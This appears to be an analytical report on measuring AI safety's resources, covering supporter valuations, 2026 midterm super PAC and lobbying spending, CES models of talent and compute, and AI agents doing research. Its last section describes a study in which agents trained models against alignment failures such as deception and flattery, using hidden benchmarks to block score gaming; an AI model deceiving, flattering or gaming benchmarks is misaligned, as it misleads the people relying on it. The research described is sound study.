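AVE survived decades of criticism because it was easy to calculate and gave managers a figure in dollars. In a 2009 survey of more than 500 practitioners, it was the third most popular way to judge communication, and about 35% were satisfied with it. The $100 figure for a supporter has a similar appeal and no better evidence behind it.

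### What a reader is worth to a movement

Rethink Priorities also asked about attention in its 2024 survey of effective altruism leaders. Respondents estimated how many people would have to hear about effective altruism in some depth, for example through a long article, for that to be as valuable as the movement gaining 1,000 highly engaged members. The median answer was 1 million.

Rethink Priorities reports that one highly engaged member was worth about 10,000 readers. But 1 million divided by 1,000 is 1,000, so either the median or the ratio must be wrong. This tenfold difference equals 2 points on the crowdedness scale. Individual answers also varied by several orders of magnitude, and some respondents said they found the question difficult.

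Either ratio leads to strange totals when combined with the survey's other answers. The same group valued a new member with the potential of a typical junior hire at $2.04 million on average, over a lifetime. If a highly engaged member is worth about that much, each reader is worth $2,040 at the lower ratio and $204 at the higher one, and a magazine article with 500,000 readers is worth $1.02 billion or $102 million. The first figure is more than half of all the grants AI safety is expected to receive in 2026. The calculation mixes a mean with a median, and a highly engaged member may be worth less than a hire, but neither problem is likely to explain a figure that large.

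The survey told respondents to assume that none of the readers would become highly engaged themselves. If they followed this instruction, they must have valued readers for something other than becoming future members, such as making the public friendlier. That fits the input and multiplier positions better than the view that attention is only a sign. However, Rethink Priorities thought respondents might have struggled to separate this kind of benefit from the value of gaining members.

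Some audiences also matter much more than others, which a single price per reader doesn't reflect. The median respondent considered outreach to current policymakers 5 times as valuable as outreach to undergraduates at top universities, and outreach to very wealthy people 7.5 times as valuable.

### What political money bought in 2026

Campaign spending is easier to count than other forms of political attention because it is already measured in dollars. In the United States, most large outside spending on elections goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate that spending with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts spending by Public First, which favours stricter regulation, at more than $63 million by the group's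 own count. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and ran unsuccessfully for Congress. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

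One race is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the largest study of lobbying. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues on which organisations were lobbying the US government. After four years, policy on about 60% of them hadn't changed, and a side's resources were only weakly linked to its success. Part of the book's explanation is that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, in which wealthy groups often did well. Rich and poor groups are also often on the same side of an issue. So money may have a large effect on policy over decades and still predict very little about which side succeeds in the next four years.

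Win rates make campaign money look more effective than it is. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows a similar effect for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but 10 of 18 competitive races, and about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

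A super PAC can also have influence without spending. White thinks much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Leading the Future began by announcing $140 million in commitments, far more than the $54 million it is known to have spent. Unspent commitments pay for no research, but announcing them can be enough to make a legislator drop a bill.

Opponents' spending should be reported beside the total as a separate figure, not subtracted from it. Subtracting Leading the Future's $54 million from Public First's $63 million would leave $9 million and make political work on AI safety look as if it had received almost no money. But opponents' spending doesn't restore good opportunities to spend money, and it can make an extra dollar either more or less useful. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning equals her supporters' share of the spending. If supporters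 have spent $15 million and opponents $8 million, another $1 million from supporters raises her chance by 1.4 percentage points. It would raise her chance by 1.6 points if opponents had spent $15 million, and by 1.1 points if they had spent $60 million.

NDTV Profit notes that stopping or weakening a federal bill is much easier than passing one, because a bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a veto. Opponents of reform therefore probably get more from each dollar than its supporters do.

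Direct lobbying costs less than elections, but the figures are harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives third-quarter filings of $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports $5.9 million for Meta. The first three filings total $5.79 million, but a watchdog group put the total for those companies at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while Anthropic and OpenAI use the lobbying law's.

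Lobbying filings do not separate safety from other business. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Anthropic's filings covered export controls, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres, while OpenAI's included copyright. Counting Anthropic's whole lobbying budget as AI safety spending would therefore include money spent on the company's ordinary interests.

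### Why a political dollar is not a research dollar

A grant to a university laboratory and a gift to a super PAC are both in dollars, but US law treats them differently. Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income. In return, charities can't support or oppose candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Social welfare organisations, another kind of nonprofit, can lobby without limit and do some election work, but gifts to them aren't deductible, and neither are gifts to super PACs.

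Suppose a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar she gives to charity. Political gifts aren't deductible, so a $1 million political gift costs her as much as a $1.54 million gift to charity. At that rate, Public First's $63 million cost its donors as much as $97 million in charitable grants. The adjustment hardly affects the field's total, since $97 million is only about 5% of the grants expected for 2026.

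The restriction on use matters more. A donor who hasn't yet given her money can spend it on research or politics, but once she gives it to a charity, it can't go to a campaign. A field with $1.8 billion in grants may therefore still be short of money for politics. Donors can also add their own limits. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections.

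Gifts made directly to candidates are also limited. In the 2026 elections one person could give a candidate at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election, so raising $7 million for a candidate this way takes at least 1,000 people. Here supporters are an input that a large donor can't replace. Their value is also easy to calculate because it is the amount each gives, which may be far more or less than $100.

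### Attention to AI in 2026 under each position

By November 2026, AI had become a major political subject in the United States. NDTV Profit cites an NBC exit poll in which two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

How much voters cared is less clear. In exit polling cited by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), published shortly before the election, reported polls in which voters didn't rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. These findings can both be true, because a voter can call five issues major but has to choose among them when she ranks them. The ranking therefore reflects the scarcity of attention that Simon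 described.

If attention is an input, the result depends almost entirely on who counts as a supporter. Suppose 110 million people voted, roughly as many as in other recent midterms. Two thirds of them is about 73 million, or $7.3 billion at $100 each. That scores 2.3, compared with 3.5 for the $1.8 billion in grants. Under 80,000 Hours' rule of using the largest column, the field would look four times as crowded as it does from grants alone. But the column is for active supporters, and answering a pollster doesn't make someone active. If one in a hundred of these voters took any action, they would count as $73 million, and the score would stay at 3.5 because grants would be the largest column.

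Many voters who worry about AI also worry about problems that AI safety grants don't address. Someone who fears a higher electricity bill and someone who fears losing control of AI may vote for the same candidate, but 80,000 Hours would regard the first voter as indirect support at most.

If attention is a multiplier, it mainly affects policy work. About 45% of the people in the 2025 staff count worked on policy, governance or advocacy. If the same share of the 2026 grants pays for such work, and public concern doubles what it achieves, the total rises to the equivalent of $2.6 billion and the score falls to 3.2. The field then looks more crowded to a new technical researcher, though her work is no less useful. It is simpler to leave the total alone and raise the tractability estimate for policy work, since that is what a policy window changes.

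| Position | Treatment of the 73 million worried voters | Total | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, everyone counted | $100 each, replacing the grants as the largest column | $7.3 billion | 2.3 |
| Input, 1% active | $100 each, added to the grants | $1.9 billion | 3.5 |
| Multiplier | Policy work counts double | $2.6 billion | 3.2 |
| Outcome | Left out | $1.8 billion | 3.5 |
| Sign | Left out until new resources arrive | $1.8 billion | 3.5 |

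If attention is an outcome, it matters what caused it. NDTV Profit links the growing concern to data centre construction and a series of AI-enabled hacks. Safety advocates caused neither, so they can probably claim only part of the credit. The clearest political result so far is September's voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump described it as "morally binding", and it counts as modest progress until the companies act on it.

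Attention could also be a sign of more resources. If companies hire auditors for outside audits, the auditors' work will enter a later year's total. But attention has been an unreliable guide to growth before. After effective altruism organisations stopped concentrating on reaching new people around 2017, their web traffic and media coverage slowed while the number of committed members kept growing. Public concern also did not produce most of the money in 2026, since more than half of the expected grants come from Coefficient Giving, which was funding AI safety long before the midterms.

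The attention of a few people inside AI companies may matter more than that of millions outside. Employees of these companies expressed concern in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but a count of working hours would miss it because signing a letter takes minutes. In the supporters column, at $100 per supporter, a thousand signatures would be worth $100,000. Yet after the Bores race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, decided to withdraw a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, a decision that followed objections from employees, according to NDTV Profit. Matching that sum would take 250,000 supporters. Employees have this influence because they can withhold labour their company needs, and voters can't.

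The episode also shows that attention can mobilise opponents. Leading the Future spent $8 million helping to defeat Bores, and the victory energised the people it was trying to discourage. Advocates of regulation could mobilise their own opponents in the same way, and a total that counts only supporters would make their campaign look like a success.

The best estimate today counts officials' hours and campaign spending but leaves public concern out of the total. That keeps the score at about 3.5, but the score doesn't capture every change in neglectedness. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) distinguishes a count of people or dollars from another common meaning of neglectedness, that someone cares about a problem much more than the rest of society does. In that second sense, AI safety was probably much less neglected after the midterms than a year earlier, even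 if voters' concern had not yet led to funding for a single researcher.

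## When inputs need one another

In Kingdon's account of policy windows, public concern and a prepared proposal each achieve little alone. The same can be true of money, researchers, compute and access to models. An evaluator can't do her job without a model to test, and a grant for new researchers achieves little if nobody has time to supervise them.

One objection to adding up a field's resources at all is that safety work needs several inputs together, so what one more unit of an input achieves depends on how much of the others there is. Two fields can have the same total but very different mixes, so a donor or job-seeker can't use the total to work out what an extra unit would achieve, even though that was the reason for calculating it.

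Each step of the objection is partly true. Much safety work does need several inputs, as Anthropic's halt to cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 showed, but some projects need little except a capable person and a few thousand dollars of compute. An unbalanced mix does a lot of damage if nothing can replace the missing input, but very little if other inputs easily can. Fields keep different mixes only if something stops funders from correcting a bad one. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how easily the inputs replace one another and how quickly funders can change the mix.

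### The formula

Economists usually describe such cases with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Y is the work achieved. L is one input, such as researchers' time, and K is another, such as compute, each in units that cost the same. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of L relative to K. The number r is never more than 1 and can be negative, and it sets how well one input replaces the other. Economists convert it into the elasticity of substitution:

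elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The elasticity measures how far a buyer shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing countries, distinguishes values above and below 1. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and firms tend to use cheaper AI in place of workers. Below 1, they are complements, so cheaper AI makes each worker more productive and firms want more workers.

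At r = 1 the elasticity is infinite and the formula becomes a weighted sum. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that in this limit a unit of AI replaces the same amount of human labour however much AI there already is. An analyst who counts every researcher as $317,000, whatever else the field has, is in effect assuming a similarly fixed rate of exchange between researchers and money.

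As r approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a). One proposal for measuring a field's effective resources uses this formula with a = 0.5, multiplying the square root of funding by the square root of talent. As r falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls to zero and Y becomes the smaller of L and K, so the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

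A whole field can be more flexible than any organisation in it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models an economy in which every firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions, but under some additional assumptions the economy as a whole follows a CES function with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1. Similarly, a laboratory that needs one supervisor for every three juniors can't do without the supervisor, but the field can move juniors to organisations that need less supervision.

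### Two fields with the same total

Suppose two fields each have 100 units of resources, and a = 0.5 in both. One has 50 units of each input, and the other has 90 of one and 10 of the other.

The balanced field produces 50 however easily one input can replace another. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, the lopsided field also produces 50, which is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10. At an elasticity of 1, it produces the square root of 90 × 10, or 30. At 0.5, where r = −1, it produces 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 90 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or 18. If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, it produces 10.

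Differentiating the formula gives the effect of one more unit of K:

dY/dK = (1 − a) × (Y ÷ K)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

The expression for L is the same, with a in place of 1 − a. At an elasticity of 0.5, an extra unit of the scarce input adds 0.5 × (18 ÷ 10)², or 1.62, and one of the plentiful input adds 0.5 × (18 ÷ 90)², or 0.02. The output rate between them is therefore 81 plentiful units to one scarce unit.

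| Elasticity | Output of the balanced field | Output of the lopsided field | One more scarce unit adds | One more plentiful unit adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50 | 50 | 0.5 (1%) | 0.5 (1%) |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 1.5 (5%) | 0.17 (0.6%) |
| 0.5 | 50 | 18 | 1.62 (9%) | 0.02 (0.1%) |
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0 |

The percentages are relative to what the lopsided field already produces. They belong in the neglectedness formula, where the term is the percentage increase in effort from an extra unit. The total of 100 implies a 1% increase for any unit. At an elasticity of 0.5, that is nine times too low for the scarce input and nine times too high for the plentiful one.

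When the elasticity is below 1, adding more of one input can raise output only up to a ceiling. With 10 units of the scarce input and an elasticity of 0.5, the lopsided field can never produce more than 20. If a donor multiplied the plentiful input by ten, from 90 to 900, output would rise from 18 to 19.8. The sum of the two inputs would rise from 100 to 910, so the crowdedness score would fall by 1.9 points even though output grew only 10%.

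### When one figure is enough

Several inputs can be combined into a single index only if the rate at which they replace one another doesn't depend on anything outside the index. Economists call this condition weak separability. Access to a model's internals can break it. Suppose one team has ten researchers and $1 million of compute, and another has five researchers and $1.5 million. Without access, a year of a researcher's time can replace $50,000 of compute, so the teams are equivalent to $1.5 million and $1.75 million of compute, and the second is larger. With access, researchers need far fewer queries, and a year of their time replaces $200,000 of compute. The teams are then equivalent to $3 million and $2.5 million, and the first is larger. No index of people and compute alone can rank the two teams correctly in both situations.

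Weak separability makes an index possible, but the index may be a complicated function, such as the CES formula, rather than a sum in dollars. Adding up dollars works if buyers also pay the same prices and choose the cheapest mix. In the example, the cheapest mix is half and half. At that mix, moving a dollar from one input to the other gains nothing, and output is half the total whatever the elasticity. More generally, if twice as much of everything produces twice as much work, 1% more spending in the cheapest mix produces 1% more work. This is true both for a field that spends mostly on compute and for one that spends mostly on salaries, so the total in dollars is then exactly the right measure for neglectedness.

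The mix of inputs doesn't have to be perfect. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a field with a 60-40 split still produces 48, compared with 50 for an even split. A unit of the scarcer input is worth 2.25 times as much as a unit of the other, but the value the total gives either one is off by a factor of only 1.5.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, rely on both conditions to measure research inside AI companies. They combine researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into one quantity, "R&D effort", assuming that all three interact with past progress in the same way. They show that if a company buys the cheapest mix, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Effort therefore grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted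 by spending.

Suppose a field spends 60% of its budget on staff and 40% on compute. Over a year, it employs 20% more people at the same pay and doubles its use of compute, while the price of compute falls by 30%. Its spending rises by 28%, but its effort rises by a factor of 1.2^0.6 × 2^0.4, which is a 47% increase. Cunningham and colleagues would reach the same kind of answer by dividing spending by a price index, but they found no ready-made index for AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't.

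They note that even if a company doesn't buy the cheapest mix, its spending shares still reveal what it believes about the value of each input. This is more useful for a company that can hire people and buy chips as it likes than for nonprofits, which often can't find supervisors at any salary they could offer and can't buy deep access to models at all.

### What leaders expected from a doubling

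The simplest way to find out which input is scarce is to ask people what they could do with twice as much of each. In the 2017 survey of effective altruism organisations, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much more good their organisation would do over three years, compared with no change, if its funding doubled, and how much more if its quality-adjusted pool of applicants doubled. Eighteen people answered.

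| | Double the funding | Double the talent pool | Implied elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by organisation size | 28% | 49% | 0.7 |
| Plain average | 36% | 48% | 1.1 |
| Median | 28% | 40% | 0.5 |

The last column is calculated from the survey's weighted averages. Since 2^0.36 is 1.28 and 2^0.58 is 1.49, these averages imply that 1% more funding adds about 0.36% more good and 1% more talent adds about 0.58%. These percentages are called output elasticities, and they mean that 1% more talent was worth about as much as 1.6% more funding.

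The elasticity of substitution needs one more assumption, that doubling both inputs would double the good done. If s is the current weight of talent in the CES formula, the two answers become

1.49^r = s × 2^r + (1 − s)

1.28^r = (1 − s) × 2^r + s

Adding the two equations eliminates s and leaves 1.49^r + 1.28^r = 1 + 2^r. The only nonzero solution is r = −0.42, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7. So by these figures talent and money were complements, though they did not have to be used in fixed proportions.

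This result depends heavily on the assumed gain from doubling both. The elasticity would be 1 if that gain were only 91%, and talent and money would be perfect substitutes if it were 75%. The survey is good evidence that talent was scarcer than money in 2017, but very weak evidence about how well one could replace the other, because the leaders weren't asked about doubling both.

The survey has other faults. An organisation with twice as many applicants can choose better people, but it may lack the money or managers to hire more of them. Money also affects the number of applicants, since higher salaries attract more. The answers varied widely too. For a doubling of funding, the 10th percentile was 4% and the 90th was 71%, so some organisations had almost no use for more money and others were badly short of it. 80,000 Hours also found that many respondents had answered one of the trickier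 questions with 1/x instead of x.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours added a warning that its talk of "talent gaps" had confused people, and that it was more useful to name the specific skills whose shortage held back work on a problem. The formula supports this, because if experienced supervisors and new graduates are complements, "talent" covers inputs that need one another, and a survey that combines them can find a shortage of talent in a field with thousands of unemployed graduates.

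Cunningham and colleagues propose a better survey for AI companies, which would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The 2017 survey lacked the last of these answers. They would prefer an experiment that gives teams random amounts of staff and compute, but concede it would be expensive. A safety funder could ask its grantees the same three questions for almost nothing, and the answers would be more relevant than anything now available.

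### Estimates from AI companies

Economists have tried to work out the elasticity between compute and researchers from what AI companies buy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations of one company in one year. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies

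ln(compute ÷ staff) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

So if compute per employee rises by 2% whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2.

The first estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. As compute became cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

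But researchers who want to improve a large model may need to run experiments of a similar size, and the largest models have grown much faster than compute has become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its latest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this version, adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves almost nothing.

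The two estimates come from the same companies and years. They differ only in what counts as a unit of compute, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They repeated both with other samples and other ways of calculating prices. Estimates from the first version ranged from 0.89 to 2.77, and those from the second from −0.77 to 0.13. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, though 0.89 is slightly below 1 and would make the inputs complements in the first version too.

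The data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had reliable wage data only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and their staff counts include salespeople and office managers. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This matters most for the second version, because the assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

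Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that casts doubt on the ratio. According to that estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs, which is nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may define training differently, and a ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't matter. But when estimates for the best-documented company differ 27-fold, it's hard to be confident that the ratio held steady for a decade. Cunningham and colleagues now call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

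Other researchers have chosen a number instead of estimating one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He took it from a model by Epoch AI, and reports that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67. These figures are based on studies of how whole economies replace workers with machines. In his model, compute means the chips that run AI researchers, not those that people use for experiments. Once AI systems can do a large enough share of research tasks, his two inputs add up, since people and AI can then do the same work.

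*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* uses a range of 0.8 to 1.6 for the elasticity of substitution between AI and ordinary employees, based on indirect evidence. Within that range, the two could be either complements or substitutes. None of these studies covers safety research, so an analyst who needs a value there could reasonably use one between 0.5 and 1, but would be guessing.

### A model with one budget and two inputs

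*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses the CES formula to model how funders should spend money to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. The model's inputs are research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how other people develop AGI, for example through personal connections or laws. The formula combines the two into "preparedness", and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.

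The elasticity changes what the funder should buy. With Cook and Corlouer's starting values, the field already has much more research than influence, after weighting each by its importance. If the two are very poor substitutes, the funder should spend quickly to get more influence. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, because research is cheaper. In the standard case, which lies between these extremes, the best plan splits the money roughly equally between them.

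The size of the budget still matters a great deal. Cutting the standard $4 billion budget to a tenth lowers the model's discounted chance of success from 32% to 9%, and a tenfold increase raises it to 67%. A single dollar figure is informative here, even though the inputs are imperfect substitutes, because one funder controls all the money and can move it to whichever input is short.

The model's numbers deserve little weight. It has around 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes no longer. Cook and Corlouer expected its biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research other people pay for. It therefore can't represent a field in which several funders each supply a different input and nobody controls the mix.

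### Money buys the other inputs, but slowly

The best reply to the objection is that funders rarely have to supply the plentiful input. Grants can pay for compute, training programmes and salaries that attract people from other fields. With an elasticity of 0.5, a dollar that buys a unit of the scarce input increases the work in the lopsided field by 9%, compared with 1% for a dollar in the balanced field. For a donor who can buy the scarce input, the total of 100 makes the lopsided field look more crowded than it is.

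If every donor did this, the shortage would disappear. Moving 40 units from the plentiful input to the scarce one raises output from 18 to 50, and after that the total is accurate. The objection is therefore strongest in the short run, when the mix is hard to change.

In the 2017 survey, the median organisation valued $100 now as highly as $114 a year later. At that rate, a dollar that has to wait three years for a researcher to finish training loses about a third of its value, and the 9% becomes about 6%, still far above the 1% that the total implies. For someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years, the right discount is steeper, and a supervisor who needs ten years of experience may be ready too late to help.

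Spending faster doesn't fully solve this, because a field can use only so much money well in a year. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling a year's spending on research would make the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. On that guess, a sum spread evenly over ten years would buy five times as much research as the same sum spent in one year, before allowing for work that goes out of date.

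When money is plentiful, a gift may go to a project that would have found funding anyway. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that such a gift isn't wasted, because it frees another donor's money for later.

The reply fails for inputs that nobody sells. A funder can't buy permission to study an unreleased model, however long it waits, and it may not be able to buy a particular official's trust. If one of these inputs limits the work, the extra dollar does belong in the bottom rows of the table of two fields.

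### How large the error is

Another reply is that 80,000 Hours' scale is so coarse that the mix of inputs barely affects the score. At an elasticity of 0.5, the lopsided field produces 18, the same as a balanced field with a total of 36. Scoring the lopsided field on its total of 100 instead of 36 lowers its crowdedness score by 0.9 points. The next table repeats this calculation for the elasticities above.

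| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Output of the lopsided field | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, compute | 2.58 | 42 | 0.1 |
| 2017 survey, plain average | 1.1 | 31 | 0.4 |
| 2017 survey, weighted average | 0.7 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Tadepalli | 0.61 | 21 | 0.8 |
| 2017 survey, median | 0.5 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | about 0 | 10 | 1.4 |

All of these errors are well below the 4 points that 80,000 Hours requires before it has reasonable confidence in a ranking. Whitfill and Wu's results leave the elasticity very uncertain, but that uncertainty amounts to about 1.3 points. The error is larger when the mix is more extreme. With 99 units of one input and 1 of the other, it is 2.8 points at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.4 points in fixed proportions.

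But these errors concern the size of the effort, while donors and job-seekers need to know the effect of one more unit. Across the same elasticities, an extra unit of the scarce input in the lopsided field achieves 2 to 10 times as much as the total implies, a difference of 0.6 to 2 points. An extra unit of the plentiful input achieves anywhere from nothing to nine tenths as much as the total implies, and zero cannot be expressed in points.

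So the reply is good enough for someone who compares AI safety with malaria and can offer whatever each field lacks, but not for a graduate who can offer only her own time. If a fifth of technical staff can supervise newcomers, as guessed earlier, there is one supervisor for every 17 to 21 people who finish a fellowship in 2026. If there should be one for every three, her extra year may add very little, while an experienced researcher who joins from another field makes room for three more people. Any total that counts the graduate and the researcher at $317,000 each leaves out this difference.

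### Lists, the scarcest input, and weights

An analyst who accepts the objection could list the inputs without adding them. The list would be accurate and show which input is short, but readers could use it to rank two fields only if one had less of every input. A field with 40 units of one input and 8 of the other is clearly smaller than the field with 90 and 10. The list doesn't show whether the field with 90 and 10 is smaller than the field with 50 and 50. Someone who has to choose between fields will combine the numbers anyway, probably with a rate that nobody else can see.

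The analyst could also score each field on its scarcest input, the opposite of 80,000 Hours' rule of using the largest column. This is correct if the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. Otherwise it understates the effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, the lopsided field produces 18, but this rule would score it at 10. The analyst also still needs exchange rates, because identifying the scarcest input requires knowing how much of each the work needs. With 1,100 people and $550 million, AI safety could be short of people or short of money, depending on how much money one person's work requires. The answer also changes as funders respond to it. In the lopsided field, the scarce input stops being scarce once funders have moved 40 units into it from the plentiful one.

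Weights work better than either. Let e be the percentage by which 1% more of an input raises the work achieved, and X the amount of that input. One more unit then raises the work by

e ÷ X

In the lopsided field with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, e is 0.9 for the scarce input, and 0.9 ÷ 10 gives the 9% in the table. To calculate this, the analyst needs only the amount of each input and an answer to the doubling question for each, not the CES formula or an elasticity of substitution.

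Suppose the 2017 answers applied to AI safety in 2025, with e at 0.36 for money and 0.58 for people. One more person would raise output by 0.58 ÷ 1,100, or 0.05%. Another $317,000 would raise it by 0.36 × 0.317 ÷ 550, or 0.02%. A person would then be worth about 2.5 times what they cost to employ, or roughly $800,000 a year. That figure is too unreliable to use, because the survey is nine years old and asked about applicants at organisations that mostly worked on other problems. But it is an output rate, which employers' answers about the price of a recent hire could not provide, and a current survey of safety organisations could give better values than 0.36 and 0.58.

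The weights apply to small changes from the present mix of inputs, so they go out of date when the mix shifts. In 2017 the leaders rated their organisations 2.5 out of 4 for talent constraints and 1.2 for funding constraints. In 2023, after FTX's collapse, two of the movement's funds announced that they were short of money. A funder that asked the doubling question every year could have seen the change in the answers, but a total calculated with a fixed exchange rate would not have shown it.

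## Research done by AI systems

The weights in the previous section treat researchers and compute as separate inputs. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the two harder to separate because they turn compute into something like researcher time. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any moment on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An analyst could measure this labor by the agents' cost, the number running, the time people would need to get the same results, the share of the work that AI leads, or the overall speedup in research, and the answers can differ nearly 200-fold.

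### Agents and what they cost to run

Agents run around the clock, so 30,000 of them work about 263 million hours a year. At 2,000 hours to a full-time year, that is about 131,000 FTE, or 120 times the 1,100 people in the 2025 count of AI safety staff. The OECD's rule that nobody counts as more than one FTE, which was written for people, would reduce the total to 30,000.

Neither number is a good guide to how much research gets done. An agent may spend hours waiting for a training run to finish, and an engineer can split one job among ten agents without getting more done. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from this platform, each agent made about 45 an hour, but a decision may be very minor.

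Most of the agents weren't working on safety either. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 12% of the compute for research done by AI, and 6% of the compute for all AI research and development. If the agents divided their time in the same way, 3,600 of them worked on safety, equivalent to about 15,800 FTE.

Measuring by cost gives a much smaller figure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour in model-usage fees, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, 30,000 agents cost about $1.05 billion a year, enough to employ 3,300 people at $317,000 each. Anthropic's agents may run on more expensive models than the one in that experiment, but they would have to cost $160 an hour for the two measures to agree.

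### Human-equivalent hours

Human-equivalent hours are the hours a skilled person would need to get the same result as an AI system. Estimating them requires giving people and AI systems the same problem and comparing what they produce, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues did.

One study had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests, all of which already had public benchmarks. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes using it to train a small open-weight model on one GPU, saw the score, and tried again. The agents could read one another's results.

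A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

score = (trained model's result − untrained model's result) ÷ (perfect result − untrained model's result)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A method that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed while neglecting one benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, and kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

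Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working for 6.4 hours is 32 agent-hours, or about $130. The researchers supplied about four ideas per failure, which took up to 34 hours, or about $5,100. On these figures, an agent's hour was worth about as much as a researcher's, at about a fortieth of the cost.

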